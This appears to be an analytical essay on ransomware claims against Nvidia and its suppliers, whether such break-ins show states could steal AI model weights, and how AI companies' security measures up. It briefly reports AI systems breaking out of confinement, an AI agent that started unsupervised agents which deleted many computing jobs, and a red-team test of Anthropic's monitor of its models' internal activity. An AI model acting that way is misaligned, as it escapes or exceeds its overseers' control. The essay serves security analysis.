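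Early in October The Gentlemen, another extortion group, listed the Taiwanese company Jentech Precision Industrial and claimed to have more than 9 TB of its data. Jentech makes heat spreaders and liquid-cooling parts for Nvidia's AI chips, and the group named Nvidia, AMD, Intel and TSMC among Jentech's customers. Realtid's *Hackare hotar Nvidia med dataläcka* reports that the tracking site Ransomnews found no confirmation of a break-in.

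### The claims against Nvidia in November and December 2026

On 18 November 2026 the ransomware gang The Gentlemen added Nvidia to its website with a countdown of roughly ten days. The entry had Nvidia's logo and stock ticker but no files, screenshots or indication of what the gang had taken or when, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Faces Hack Claim From the Gentlemen Ransomware Gang*.

Nvidia answered the next day that it was investigating an incident that may have affected a third-party partner. A spokesperson told the technology site The Register that the company had "found no indication that Nvidia systems or networks were affected", as quoted in TechRadar's *Nvidia confirms it is investigating possible third-party data breach* (2026). This was firmer than Nvidia's first statement in 2022, which did not say whether anything had been stolen. But it does not rule out a theft of Nvidia's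 documents from the partner, whom Nvidia did not name, or an intrusion that Nvidia failed to detect.

The deadline passed on 28 November, apparently without a payment, and the group then posted more samples of what it said was Nvidia's data. No one has published an independent check of the samples.

On 3 December a second group, INC Ransom, claimed to have stolen about 650 GB from Nvidia and gave the company 21 days to respond, until about 24 December. The group said the files covered projects from 2019 to 2026 and included chip software and documentation, drivers, product roadmaps, joint work with Oracle and Meta, and prototypes of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's platform for AI data centres. The Register could not verify any of this, according to Infobae's *Un grupo de ransomware afirma haber robado 650 GB de datos* (2026). INC also said it had phoned Nvidia executives and employees, and that most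 of them showed little or no interest.

The evidence for INC's claim is 25 screenshots. *NVIDIA Hit with a massive 650GB data theft claim by INC Ransom* (Naprys, 2026) reports that the files refer to a supplier called Ingrasys, a server maker owned by Foxconn. INC's list also mentions packages of documents covered by confidentiality agreements, and companies normally prepare such packages to share with partners. Both details fit a theft from a supplier at least as well as a theft from Nvidia. They don't rule out Nvidia, which would have its own copies of the documents and correspondence with Ingrasys.

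Nvidia had not commented on INC's claim by 4 December. It said in November that it had found no indication of a compromise, but that statement concerned The Gentlemen and was not a denial of INC's later claim.

### The cases compared

The table leaves out the way in and the length of the stay, because for most of these cases neither is publicly known.

| Case | Network entered | Who vouches for the theft | What is established | What the group claimed | Grade |
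|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, February 2022 (Lapsus$) | Nvidia's | Nvidia and a London jury | Theft of staff credentials and proprietary information; a first release of about 20 GB, apparently with driver code | 1 TB, including chip designs | Confirmed |
| Samsung, March 2022 (Lapsus$) | Samsung's | Samsung | Theft of source code for Galaxy devices; about 190 GB published | Much the same | Partly confirmed |
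| AMD, June 2022 (RansomHouse) | Unclear | RansomHouse | AMD investigated | 450 GB | Claimed |
| Foxconn, May 2026 (Nitrogen) | Foxconn's, by the group's account | Nitrogen, for the chip documents | Contents unclear | 8 TB, including customers' chip documents | Claimed |
| Jentech, October 2026 (The Gentlemen) | Jentech's, by the group's account | The Gentlemen | Nothing | Over 9 TB | Claimed |
| Nvidia, November 2026 (The Gentlemen) | Unknown, possibly a partner's | The Gentlemen | Nvidia is investigating a possible incident at a partner | No size given at first | Claimed |
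| Nvidia, December 2026 (INC Ransom) | Unknown, possibly a supplier's | INC Ransom | 25 screenshots, unverified | 650 GB | Claimed |

Only the first row describes a confirmed theft of chip design secrets, and even there, no public evidence supports the group's most alarming claim, which is about the chip designs. A theft graded "claimed" may still have happened. Lapsus$'s theft from Nvidia would have had that grade on 26 February 2022, and it turned out to be real.

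### Taking an extortionist's word

The sizes in the table that the groups themselves reported, plus Samsung's 190 GB, add up to about 19 TB. The first Nvidia release and the Samsung release, the two cases in which the victim confirmed a theft, came to about 210 GB, or roughly 1% of that total. Some of the other 99% may well exist, but the total is based almost entirely on the blackmailers' own claims.

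Criminals' claims about how much they stole easily become accepted as fact when writers drop the attribution, even if nobody lies. In February 2022 HotHardware wrote that Lapsus$ "claims" to have 1 TB of Nvidia's files. Soon afterwards Doupě reported the terabyte as stolen, without attribution, and the figure was still in circulation at the trial a year and a half later.

Ransomnews had managed to verify 95 of the more than 1,100 listings on the Gentlemen's website, or about one in twelve. Aras Nazarovas, a researcher at the news site Cybernews, said the group had previously exaggerated, named the wrong victims and reused stolen data. He expected the November claim to involve misattributed data or a small breach.

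One in twelve is a minimum, however, because some real victims stay silent and leave nothing for a tracker to verify. In April 2026 the group attacked Gator Cases, an American manufacturer, and exposed data on 1,171 people. TechRadar reports that the security company Check Point found traces of more than 1,570 victims on a server belonging to one of the group's partners, which is more than the group had listed publicly by November. A website of this kind can therefore include companies that the group never breached and omit others that it did.

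Extortionists also exaggerate how much a theft matters. INC presented its haul as a threat to national security. Dominic Alvieri, a security researcher, said he wouldn't call it that, and that the attackers have to say so to get paid. A Cybernews researcher thought the files, if genuine, could help criminals deceive Nvidia's employees or attack its suppliers. That would be harmful, but much less so than the loss of a chip design.

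### Counting one archive twice

The Gentlemen and INC each announced a theft of Nvidia data in the last weeks of 2026, but the number of break-ins at Nvidia could be two, one or none. INC's archive may be a copy of the one The Gentlemen advertised, according to *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach* (Fadilpašić, 2026). If it is, and if the files came from a supplier, there was only one theft and nobody broke into Nvidia. INC insists that its break-in is new and unrelated to earlier ones, but it would have good reason to say so even if the files were second-hand.

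The way these groups do business makes duplicates likely. Both run ransomware as a service, in which the core members build the software and run the website, then rent them to partners, called affiliates, who carry out the break-ins. The Gentlemen reportedly let affiliates keep 90% of a ransom, compared with the usual 80%, and their founders had earlier worked with a rival group. An affiliate who fails to get paid through one group still has the files and can offer them to another. Nobody has shown that this happened with Nvidia's data, but INC's announcement came five days after The Gentlemen's deadline ran out.

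Stolen files can also lead to further attacks. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke the Gentlemen* describes how the group took data from a British software consultancy and later used it to attack a company in Turkey. During the negotiations, the group blamed the consultancy for the break-in and encouraged the Turkish company to sue it. A count that records only the final victim would miss the consultancy, where better security was needed.

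The references to Ingrasys, which is part of Foxconn, raise the possibility that INC's files came from the same theft that Nitrogen announced in May. The only public evidence for this is the corporate connection. INC says its files run into 2026, which is compatible with a theft in either May or November.

Investigators with access to the archives could settle much of this by computing a short digital fingerprint of each file and comparing the fingerprints across archives. Thousands of matches in the same folder structure would strongly suggest that the archives came from a single copy, but a few would prove little because Nvidia may have sent the same document to several partners. If INC's archive has files created after The Gentlemen's data left the victim's network, at least some of its material is new. Internal server names and user accounts might then show whose network the files came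 from.

Until somebody publishes such a comparison, the two claims are best counted as one unverified theft from an unknown network. Older claims are also best counted as unverified until there is evidence for them. CyberInsider's *Stormous ransomware claims it has stolen NVIDIA source code* reports that Stormous, a pro-Russian group, claimed to have taken more than 15 GB of source code and customer data from Nvidia. Four groups have now claimed to have stolen from Nvidia, and Nvidia has confirmed a theft by one of them.

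## What the chip break-ins prove about state attackers

In 2022, Jeffrey and Lennart Heim, a researcher in AI governance, cited the recent break-in at Nvidia as a warning to AI companies. The intruders seemed to be teenagers with few resources, yet they had stolen from a company that intelligence services also want to rob. A state with far more people and money should be able to do at least as well. Jeffrey and Heim also cited the 2020 Twitter hijacking, in which a small group, probably also teenagers, manipulated a few Twitter employees and took over the accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates.

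They made the point in a few sentences. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. A small criminal group took secrets from Nvidia.
2. A state has every means that the group had.
3. A state would try at least as hard to rob an AI company as the group tried to rob Nvidia.
4. AI companies are no better defended than Nvidia was in 2022.
5. The files the group took were as hard to reach as the secrets a state would want.

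If all five premises are true, a state could steal an AI company's most valuable secrets. Nvidia's admission and the London verdict establish that the group stole from Nvidia. The other four premises are less certain.

### Does a state have the same means?

An intelligence service could do almost everything that Lapsus$ is known to have done. Jeffrey says the group first got into Nvidia purely by deceiving people, then moved from one system to the next without using a zero-day. His account is unconfirmed but fits the group's known habits. A state can also deceive a help desk or buy a stolen login, or pay criminals to do either.

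Some of Lapsus$'s methods, such as advertising openly for insiders, would be hard for an intelligence service to use while staying hidden. Lapsus$ needed only some files to hold to ransom, and by its own account it had about a week in Nvidia's systems. A state that hoped to read a chip company's engineering documents for years would consider discovery after a week a failure.

Model weights are different because a thief needs only one complete copy, and the company can't take it back. A state might accept being discovered the next day if the transfer had already finished. A state therefore has the means for a quick theft. A long, quiet theft takes patience, which the intruders at NXP had but the Nvidia attackers didn't show.

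### Would it try as hard?

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six AI firms based in China of large-scale campaigns to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The firms allegedly used distillation, training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities without taking the weights. The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", as Kelley reports in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

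The accusation is good evidence of demand for American models, but weaker evidence about Chinese intelligence, since the accused are companies and the accusers work for a rival government. Distillation may even make theft less likely, because a state that can get much of a model's ability by sending it questions has less reason to risk attacking the servers that hold it. But a distilled model usually imitates the original imperfectly, so a state that wanted the original would still have to steal it.

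Chips and AI are now the "holy grail" for Chinese spies, according to Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine*, which cites a European intelligence agency's estimate that the Chinese state has around 600,000 people working on intelligence and security. That figure includes security work, so it is a poor guide to how many people steal technology. Nvidia's chief executive lost his job in November 2026 over the affair in the title, after admitting a relationship with a business associate whom US officials suspect of working with Chinese intelligence. That suspicion doesn't establish that anyone stole anything. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that national security was compromised, and it has opened an internal investigation.

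Lapsus$ moved on quickly when a target resisted. A state that decided it needed a particular company's model would probably persist much longer. It is unclear whether a state would decide this, because its best people can work on only a few operations and it has many easier sources, including models that some developers publish for anyone to download.

### Are AI companies defended like Nvidia in 2022?

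When Jeffrey and Heim wrote, at least one AI company was probably easier to steal from than Nvidia. Anthropic's security team was then just Jeffrey and one colleague, both part time. By early 2024 it had grown to a few dozen people and was due to double again.

Jeffrey describes SL3 as the level that protects a company from groups like Lapsus$. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at Anthropic and OpenAI, said in December 2026 that the two companies were "not even fully" at that level, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). If she is right, the comparison with Nvidia is still roughly fair, although nobody has published a similar rating of Nvidia's security in 2022. But anyone who accepts her judgement no longer needs Nvidia as a stand-in, because it is based on the AI companies'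 own defences.

### Did the group reach the most valuable material?

The chip break-ins are the weakest part of the argument. The evidence from Nvidia shows the theft of staff credentials and, apparently, driver code, but not of the chip designs that Lapsus$ boasted about. Jeffrey adds that the group also took some of Microsoft's source code. Many engineers need access to source code every day, so an intruder with an ordinary employee's login may be able to read it too. A company can give far fewer people access to a model's weights, in which case the same login would get the intruder into the company's network but not to the weights.

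Algorithmic insights are closer than model weights to what Lapsus$ took, because many employees can open the code and documents that contain them. The Nvidia break-in is therefore fair evidence that a state could steal an AI company's code and documents, but much weaker evidence that it could steal the weights.

### One success and an unknown number of attempts

Even where the comparison holds, one theft doesn't show how often such thefts succeed. If a criminal group tried to break into ten companies like Nvidia and succeeded once, its estimated success rate would be 10%. If it tried a thousand and succeeded once, the estimate would be 0.1%. The public would see one break-in in both cases.

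One success in ten known attempts would still leave a group's success rate very uncertain. A group that succeeds in 3% of its attempts would get exactly one success in ten about 23% of the time, and a group that succeeds in 30% would do so about 12% of the time.

The number of attempts also determines how much we can infer about a company's defences from a break-in. The next table compares two hypothetical companies, a weak one where each attempt has a 20% chance of success and a strong one where the chance is 1%. All the numbers are invented, and the attempts are independent.

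| Attempts on each company | Chance of at least one break-in at the weak company | Chance of at least one at the strong company | How many times likelier at the weak company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 20 |
| 10 | 89% | 10% | 9 |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 39% | 2.5 |
| 500 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 1 |

The break-in at Nvidia would be strong evidence of poor defences if criminals had attacked the company only once, but almost no evidence if they had attacked it 500 times, because even a well-defended company would almost certainly have been breached at least once.

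Nobody outside Nvidia knows how many serious attempts it faced before February 2022. An attempt can be anything from one deceptive email to a month of preparation, so it isn't clear what to count. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that some attacks by Lapsus$ and similar groups failed, but it didn't produce a success rate. Jeffrey and Heim also chose the Nvidia case because the teenagers who attacked the company succeeded, and a failed attempt wouldn't have served as a warning.

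The case shows that the chance of success was above zero, and even a small chance may be enough for a state that can keep trying. But attempts on the same company aren't independent, because a company that notices an attack can close the gap the attacker used. This would hinder a state with many different methods less than a group with only a few.

### What silence can tell

States don't announce their thefts, so the public record is also a poor guide to how many they have committed. Suppose criminals and states each carried out 50 thefts from technology companies, and 80% of the criminal thefts became public but only 4% of the state ones did. The record would show 40 criminal thefts and two state ones, so criminals would appear twenty times as active even though both groups had committed the same number.

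The same reasoning applies when the record is empty. The table below shows how likely a given number of thefts is to leave no public trace. These numbers are also invented.

| Chance that any one theft becomes public | One theft, no trace | Three thefts, no trace | Ten thefts, no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.8% | Under 0.001% |

If each theft has a 20% chance of becoming public, the chance that three thefts all stay hidden is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If each has an 80% chance of becoming public, the chance that all three stay hidden is below 1%.

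An empty record is still some evidence that nothing happened. Someone who starts out thinking that no thefts and three thefts are equally likely should, after seeing an empty record, be about 66% confident that there were none if each theft has a 20% chance of becoming public, and about 99% confident if that chance is 80%. People who disagree about what an empty record proves mostly disagree about how often thefts become public.

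The calculation treats the thefts as independent. If one group carried out all three with the same tools, an investigator who found one might well find the others, so the thefts would tend to be discovered together or not at all. All three would therefore be more likely to go undetected than the table suggests.

### No confirmed theft of weights

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research for governments, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. The leaks from Meta and Mistral that RAND counted don't contradict this, because those models got out through people the companies had given access to.

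No confirmed theft appears to have become public between then and early December 2026. In the closest case, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that only selected companies could test, by guessing its online location. Information exposed in a breach at Mercor, a company that makes AI training data, helped them, as did the access one of them had as a contractor evaluating Anthropic's models. These details need caution because they come from techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), an unofficial repost of Bloomberg's account. The outsiders apparently used the model without copying its weights. Like Lapsus$, they relied more on a supplier and some inside knowledge than on advanced tools.

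The absence of publicly known weight thefts is reassuring only to the extent that such thefts would become public. Jeffrey thinks they seldom would. He points out that most of the targets on leaked NSA lists never appeared in public disclosures, and in 2024 he expected that states had already stolen weights and other crucial intellectual property from AI companies. The NSA lists only partly support his view, because an organisation can be on a target list without having lost anything. Foreign organisations that the NSA spies on may also have their own reasons to keep quiet, while a theft from an American AI company would probably be more likely to come out, because its staff talk and inquisitive journalists cover it.

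AI companies may not have a duty to tell the public about a break-in. In July 2026 KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed that their AI systems had broken out of confinement, and that no rule required developers to disclose such events. Other leading developers may therefore also have had breakouts without disclosing them. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but such laws mainly protect people whose personal details have leaked, and a thief can copy a model without accessing any personal data.

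Thefts can also be missing from the public record because they take years to come out. The public learned of the break-in at NXP almost six years after it began. With the same delay, a theft of model weights in 2025 would become public around 2031. The lack of reported thefts in recent years is therefore weaker evidence that none happened than it is for earlier years, and the most capable models are all recent.

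For all these reasons, the chance that a theft would become public seems more likely to be low than high, but nobody has measured it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), a study of how to defend weights, says the risk of exfiltration (the transfer of stolen data out of a victim's network) "remains poorly understood". The absence of public cases is consistent with no thefts or with several. Jeffrey's expectation may be right, but with no public case to confirm it, it is a judgement about what states can do and want.

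### Neglect or weakness?

One objection is that simple defences would have stopped Lapsus$, so the Nvidia case shows the company's carelessness and has little to do with states. Jeffrey and Heim largely accepted the premise about defences, writing that good security practice could have prevented the attack or at least made it much more expensive. This fits the Cyber Safety Review Board's findings.

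The break-in at NXP showed, however, that carelessness helps spies too. A company that teenagers can steal from is therefore also open to states until it fixes the simple problems.

The Nvidia break-in, like the preventable one at Microsoft in 2023, can't show whether a company that had fixed all the simple weaknesses would withstand a state. The case that such a company would still be vulnerable rests on expert analysis. Bengio and colleagues report that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists protecting model weights from these attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

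### Does research travel by espionage?

A reader of the 2022 post agreed that defending against states is extremely hard but doubted that it matters much, because very little of the research that advances AI spreads through espionage. The reader has a point. Google openly published the transformer, for example, and people take what they know with them when they change jobs.

But the stolen share could be small and still important. Most research may spread openly because most of it isn't secret, while a thief would go after the few techniques a company has chosen to hold back. Successful espionage also leaves few traces, which makes the share hard to estimate, just as it makes the empty record hard to interpret. The objection is about research, so it doesn't apply to weights.

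### Stolen designs and unwritten knowledge

A more serious objection comes from research on military technology. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become so complex that copying them is much harder than it was a century ago, even for a country with good spies. They compare Germany's attempt to match British battleships before the First World War with China's attempt to imitate American stealth fighters.

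The difficulty is partly tacit knowledge, which is what skilled people know how to do but haven't written down. Andrea Gilli explained in an interview with Gady, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019), that a "myriad of individuals" each hold part of it, so a thief can't get it all by stealing blueprints or kidnapping one engineer. Stolen designs may also be out of date, or leave out how the parts fit together.

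Even the people who invented a technology can lose the ability to make it. In the 1990s the US Navy began refurbishing nuclear warheads and found that it couldn't remake a 1980s material in them, code-named Fogbank, because the people who knew how had retired or moved on without leaving records. Making it again took more than a decade and $69 million, as the Gillis recount in The Washington Post's *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019). A thief needs an industrial base as well as know-how. The Soviet Union obtained blueprints for the supersonic airliner Concorde, but its metallurgy wasn't good enough to use them. China had worked on military jet engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, but in 2019 its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests.

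A professor named Farley questioned whether the battleship and the stealth fighter are comparable, since the battleship mostly recombined existing technologies, and the Gillis defended their method in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). Jeffrey uses the F-35 to make nearly the opposite point. He says that its intellectual property cost over $50 billion and that China used much of what it stole to build a copycat fighter. Both accounts could be true, because a stolen design can save a country years of work on an aircraft's shape and electronics but still leave it without a reliable engine.

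The objection is strong for chip designs, because a design file doesn't contain production experience. China still struggles with chips after spending well over $100 billion on them in recent years, according to Mint. If Lapsus$ did have Nvidia's designs, most buyers would have had little use for them. The objection also has some force for algorithmic insights, because a training recipe can depend on small decisions that its inventors never wrote down.

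This argument is much weaker for model weights. They are more like a finished engine than a blueprint for one, and a digital copy works exactly like the original, whereas an error of a tenth of a millimetre can stall a jet engine. A thief can run the model without the experience of the people who trained it, but would need that experience to build the next one.

The Gillis also found that stolen information is most useful to a country that is "almost there" and has only one or a few problems left to solve. Engineers who worked on the F-117, an early American stealth aircraft, estimated that the last 10% of the work accounted for 40% of the cost. Chinese AI developers are closer to being "almost there" than Chinese engine makers were. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best models that anyone can download, and note that Chinese companies such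 as DeepSeek and Alibaba have become particularly important suppliers of downloadable models.

The same estimate implies a limit on what a thief could gain. A country that is less than a year behind can't save years by stealing one model, although *AI Security Priorities* warns that stolen weights could erase "potentially years" of advantage. The country could gain more if the model had an ability that general tests don't measure, such as finding weaknesses in encryption.

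## How well AI companies are defended

The thefts from Nvidia and NXP are only indirect evidence of how an AI company would fare against a state. A more direct approach is to examine the company's own defences and ask which attackers they would stop. RAND does this with five security levels, each matched to a step on its scale of attackers.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
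|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur, or an attack aimed at nobody in particular (OC1) | Strong passwords, prompt software updates |
| SL2 | A lone professional looking for an easy target (OC2) | A second proof of identity at login, encryption of stored weights |
| SL3 | An organised criminal group or an insider (OC3) | Few copies of the weights, all closely monitored; a programme to detect insiders |
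| SL4 | A routine operation by a capable state (OC4) | Weights confined to isolated systems, close vetting of staff |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states (OC5) | Complete isolation from outside networks, strict control of staff, buildings and suppliers |

RAND defines an SL3 system as one that will probably stop an OC3 attacker, so some such attackers will still succeed, and it puts no percentage on "probably". It is more cautious about SL5, saying only that one could plausibly claim the system would stop most top-priority operations.

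A thief needs only one way in, so a company's security level depends on the weakest route to its weights. If the main copy has SL4 protection but a researcher leaves another on a test server at SL2, the thief only has to defeat the SL2 protection. Jeffrey points out that a leading AI company has many routes to watch, including staff laptops, chat and document services, computers that collect training data, training clusters and customer servers. All of these depend on software that other people wrote.

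### A separate scale for insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a second scale, for algorithmic insights. It has five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five kinds of attacker. They also list 44 ways to steal an insight, compared with RAND's 38 for weights.

ISL1 and ISL2 consist of inexpensive, standard good practices that most leading developers may already follow. At ISL3 a company also sorts its information by sensitivity, looks for insider threats, divides its network into zones and checks its suppliers. At ISL4 and ISL5 researchers might work in isolated rooms that block stray electronic signals, undergo government-standard vetting and accept limits on their travel and conversations. The main principle throughout is compartmentalisation, meaning each person and computer holds only part of the secret.

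A company can score differently on the scales for weights and insights because it can gather its weights onto a few guarded servers but can't do the same with its researchers' knowledge. It may also decide that a thief is more likely to want the weights, and so aim for level 4 on weights but only level 2 on insights, as in RAND's example.

Weights can reveal techniques, so RAND requires suitable protection for weights before it counts any extra measures for insights. A company's security level for insights will therefore usually be the same as its level for weights, or lower. Public ratings of AI companies mostly concern weights, so they may make the companies look safer than they are against a state that wants their techniques.

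### Five kinds of evidence

A company's promise is the weakest evidence of its security. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes a statement, evidently from OpenAI, that outsiders use its best models only through its servers, so the weights and source code "remain controlled". The statement doesn't show how well this arrangement works. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* is more specific. It says the company "is implementing" two-party controls, which require a second employee's approval for sensitive actions. But a company can spend years implementing a measure, or apply it to only some of its systems.

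A company's report on its own security is better evidence when it admits a weakness, because doing so can drive away customers. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had found errors in its security processes and that its standard of rigour would be too low for more capable models. Self-reports mislead mainly by leaving things out. Anthropic redacted parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid telling attackers about current protections. This is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the company's account.

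Outside reviewers have less reason to be lenient than a company assessing itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. The review didn't cover the security of model weights, and reviewers of any subject depend on what the company shows them.

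Anthropic says its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports since April 2026. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

In a test in February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI models' activity inside the company. The employee found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report.

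Hired testers who break in prove that a weakness exists, but if they fail, the test shows only that attackers with the same resources and rules would probably fail too. A test by one person over a few weeks matches an OC2 operation in staff and time, whereas an OC4 operation may have 100 people for a year. Testers also rarely have permission to blackmail an employee or break into a supplier.

Real attackers don't follow such rules, so recorded incidents are the strongest evidence that a company had a weakness. A lack of them is poor evidence that a company is secure, because the record includes only what somebody noticed. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, complained that an incident caused by one of the company's models in April 2026 had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar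 failure. Casar is a critic of the company, but he took these dates from its own reply.

### Two views from 2024

In February 2024, Jeffrey's "informed guess" was that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3, meaning they could resist most opportunistic criminals but were not fully protected against a group like Lapsus$. He thought the level might vary a good deal between companies. He had left Anthropic in 2022 and was judging from outside, though he had talked to some of the people who wrote RAND's report. He expected commercial incentives to take companies to SL3, and perhaps a few of them to SL4, but no further.

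Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was much harsher in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He wrote that AI companies were "barely able to defend against scriptkiddies", amateurs who use other people's hacking tools. That would be about SL1 on RAND's scale. By his account, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, the companies did almost no background checks, and researchers talked too freely at parties. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen as saying that China was downloading all American AI research every night, but Andreessen called this his own assumption, so it adds no evidence.

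The two views conflict less than they seem to, because most of Aschenbrenner's examples concern algorithmic insights, while Jeffrey was rating the protection of weights. A company could have protected its weights at close to SL3 even if its researchers revealed techniques at parties.

Aschenbrenner based his view of weight security on Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of the leading AI companies. He wrote that it admitted to being at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. But that scale starts at a different point from RAND's. Google described level 0 as industry-standard controls and put level 1 at roughly RAND's SL3, so level 0 meant something below SL3, which is compatible with Jeffrey's guess.

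Aschenbrenner had worked inside a leading company more recently than Jeffrey, but he also had reasons to portray security as weak. OpenAI had dismissed him that spring after a dispute that, by his account, was partly about his security complaints. His essay also argues that only a government-run project could protect the most advanced AI, and poor security at private companies supports that argument.

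### What Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers

Anthropic assigns its models an AI Safety Level (ASL) and protects the more dangerous ones more strictly. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. In a report on those safeguards, Anthropic said the security measures were meant to protect model weights from non-state attackers and that the first version would almost certainly have flaws.

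The standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and hacktivists, who break in for a political cause. It also covers state programmes that use broad methods without singling out Anthropic. It excludes three groups:

- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic;
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days;
- "sophisticated insiders".

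The term "sophisticated" is misleading here because it describes an insider's access, not their skill. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic classifies any insider as sophisticated if they have lasting access to systems that process the model weights, or can request temporary access. An engineer with such access would qualify even if they had never stolen anything.

An SL3 company should probably be able to stop a researcher who misuses a valid login, but Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not require this. Anthropic could therefore fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

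Anthropic has also changed its reason for excluding states. An earlier version of its policy left them out because the company expected tests to confirm that its models would add little to a state's ability to do harm. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that stopping such attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

The February report lists ten measures. Limits on outgoing data make copying several terabytes of weights slow and conspicuous. A second employee has to approve access to the weights. Staff computers run only approved software, and employees log in with a physical key that a fake login page can't copy. The most powerful cloud logins expire after an hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved locations even if the login is valid.

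Several of these measures would have hindered Lapsus$. They would also slow a state down, but a state could wait for a slow transfer to finish or recruit one of the employees who approve access.

### Copies in other companies' data centres

Anthropic runs its models in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its weights are only as safe as the least secure of these. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that the company was probably breaking its own policy, which promised protection against corporate spies. A cloud company's own spies, with a senior executive's support, could reach the machines that hold the weights, and a computer is extremely difficult to protect from someone with unlimited physical access to it.

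Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, replied that ASL-3 protection applied to all the company's deployments, including those in the cloud. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, said that the policy did not cover this threat. Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders in a May 2025 update, the same month it first applied the standard, and Karnofsky counted people at cloud providers with access to the relevant systems as insiders.

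Habryka objected that nobody outside Anthropic would read the word that way. He estimated that under this reading there would be 2,000 to 3,000 sophisticated insiders, rather than the 50 to 100 that readers expected. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka replied that the policy's definition concerns access to the machines, which many more people have.

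Habryka guessed that there was about a 6% chance that one of the three cloud companies would attempt such a theft within a year. Karnofsky doubted that these companies even had teams for stealing from their partners. But a state could act without an executive's support by recruiting a technician at one of the data centres or getting its own agent hired there. The dispute also shows that a single word can make a large difference when a company writes the standard by which it judges itself.

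### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic repeated the exclusions in its August 2026 risk report. According to rud.is, it said that no leading developer, including itself, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new combinations of zero-days. This is strong evidence about Anthropic's own security but much weaker evidence about its rivals', since Anthropic can't inspect their defences and looks better if nobody else has done more.

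The company also expected the problem to get harder, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies. Its models are improving faster than its defences, so they will attract more sophisticated attackers. And as it blocks other ways to copy a model's abilities, such as distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. If that is right, a company that stops distillation may need to protect its weights better.

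The August report lists ten security measures and redacts caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. The February report marked only one such redaction, on the rule that a second employee must approve access. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has found more weaknesses since then or has become more careful about publishing them.

One incident in the report bears on whether Anthropic would notice a spy. An employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log gave an AI agent a task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. The deletion led Anthropic to discover that the agents were running without supervision. A human intruder who only copied files would have been much less obvious. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have prevented the incident, but its monitoring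 still doesn't cover all use of these computers.

In the other incident, contractors at companies that label training data exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut it off within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took the weights, but Anthropic's own systems had not flagged the access during the weeks it lasted.

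### The rating of December 2026

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing security assessments and two unnamed sources, according to Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the report. It is not publicly known who carried out the assessments or whether they tested the defences or only reviewed documents.

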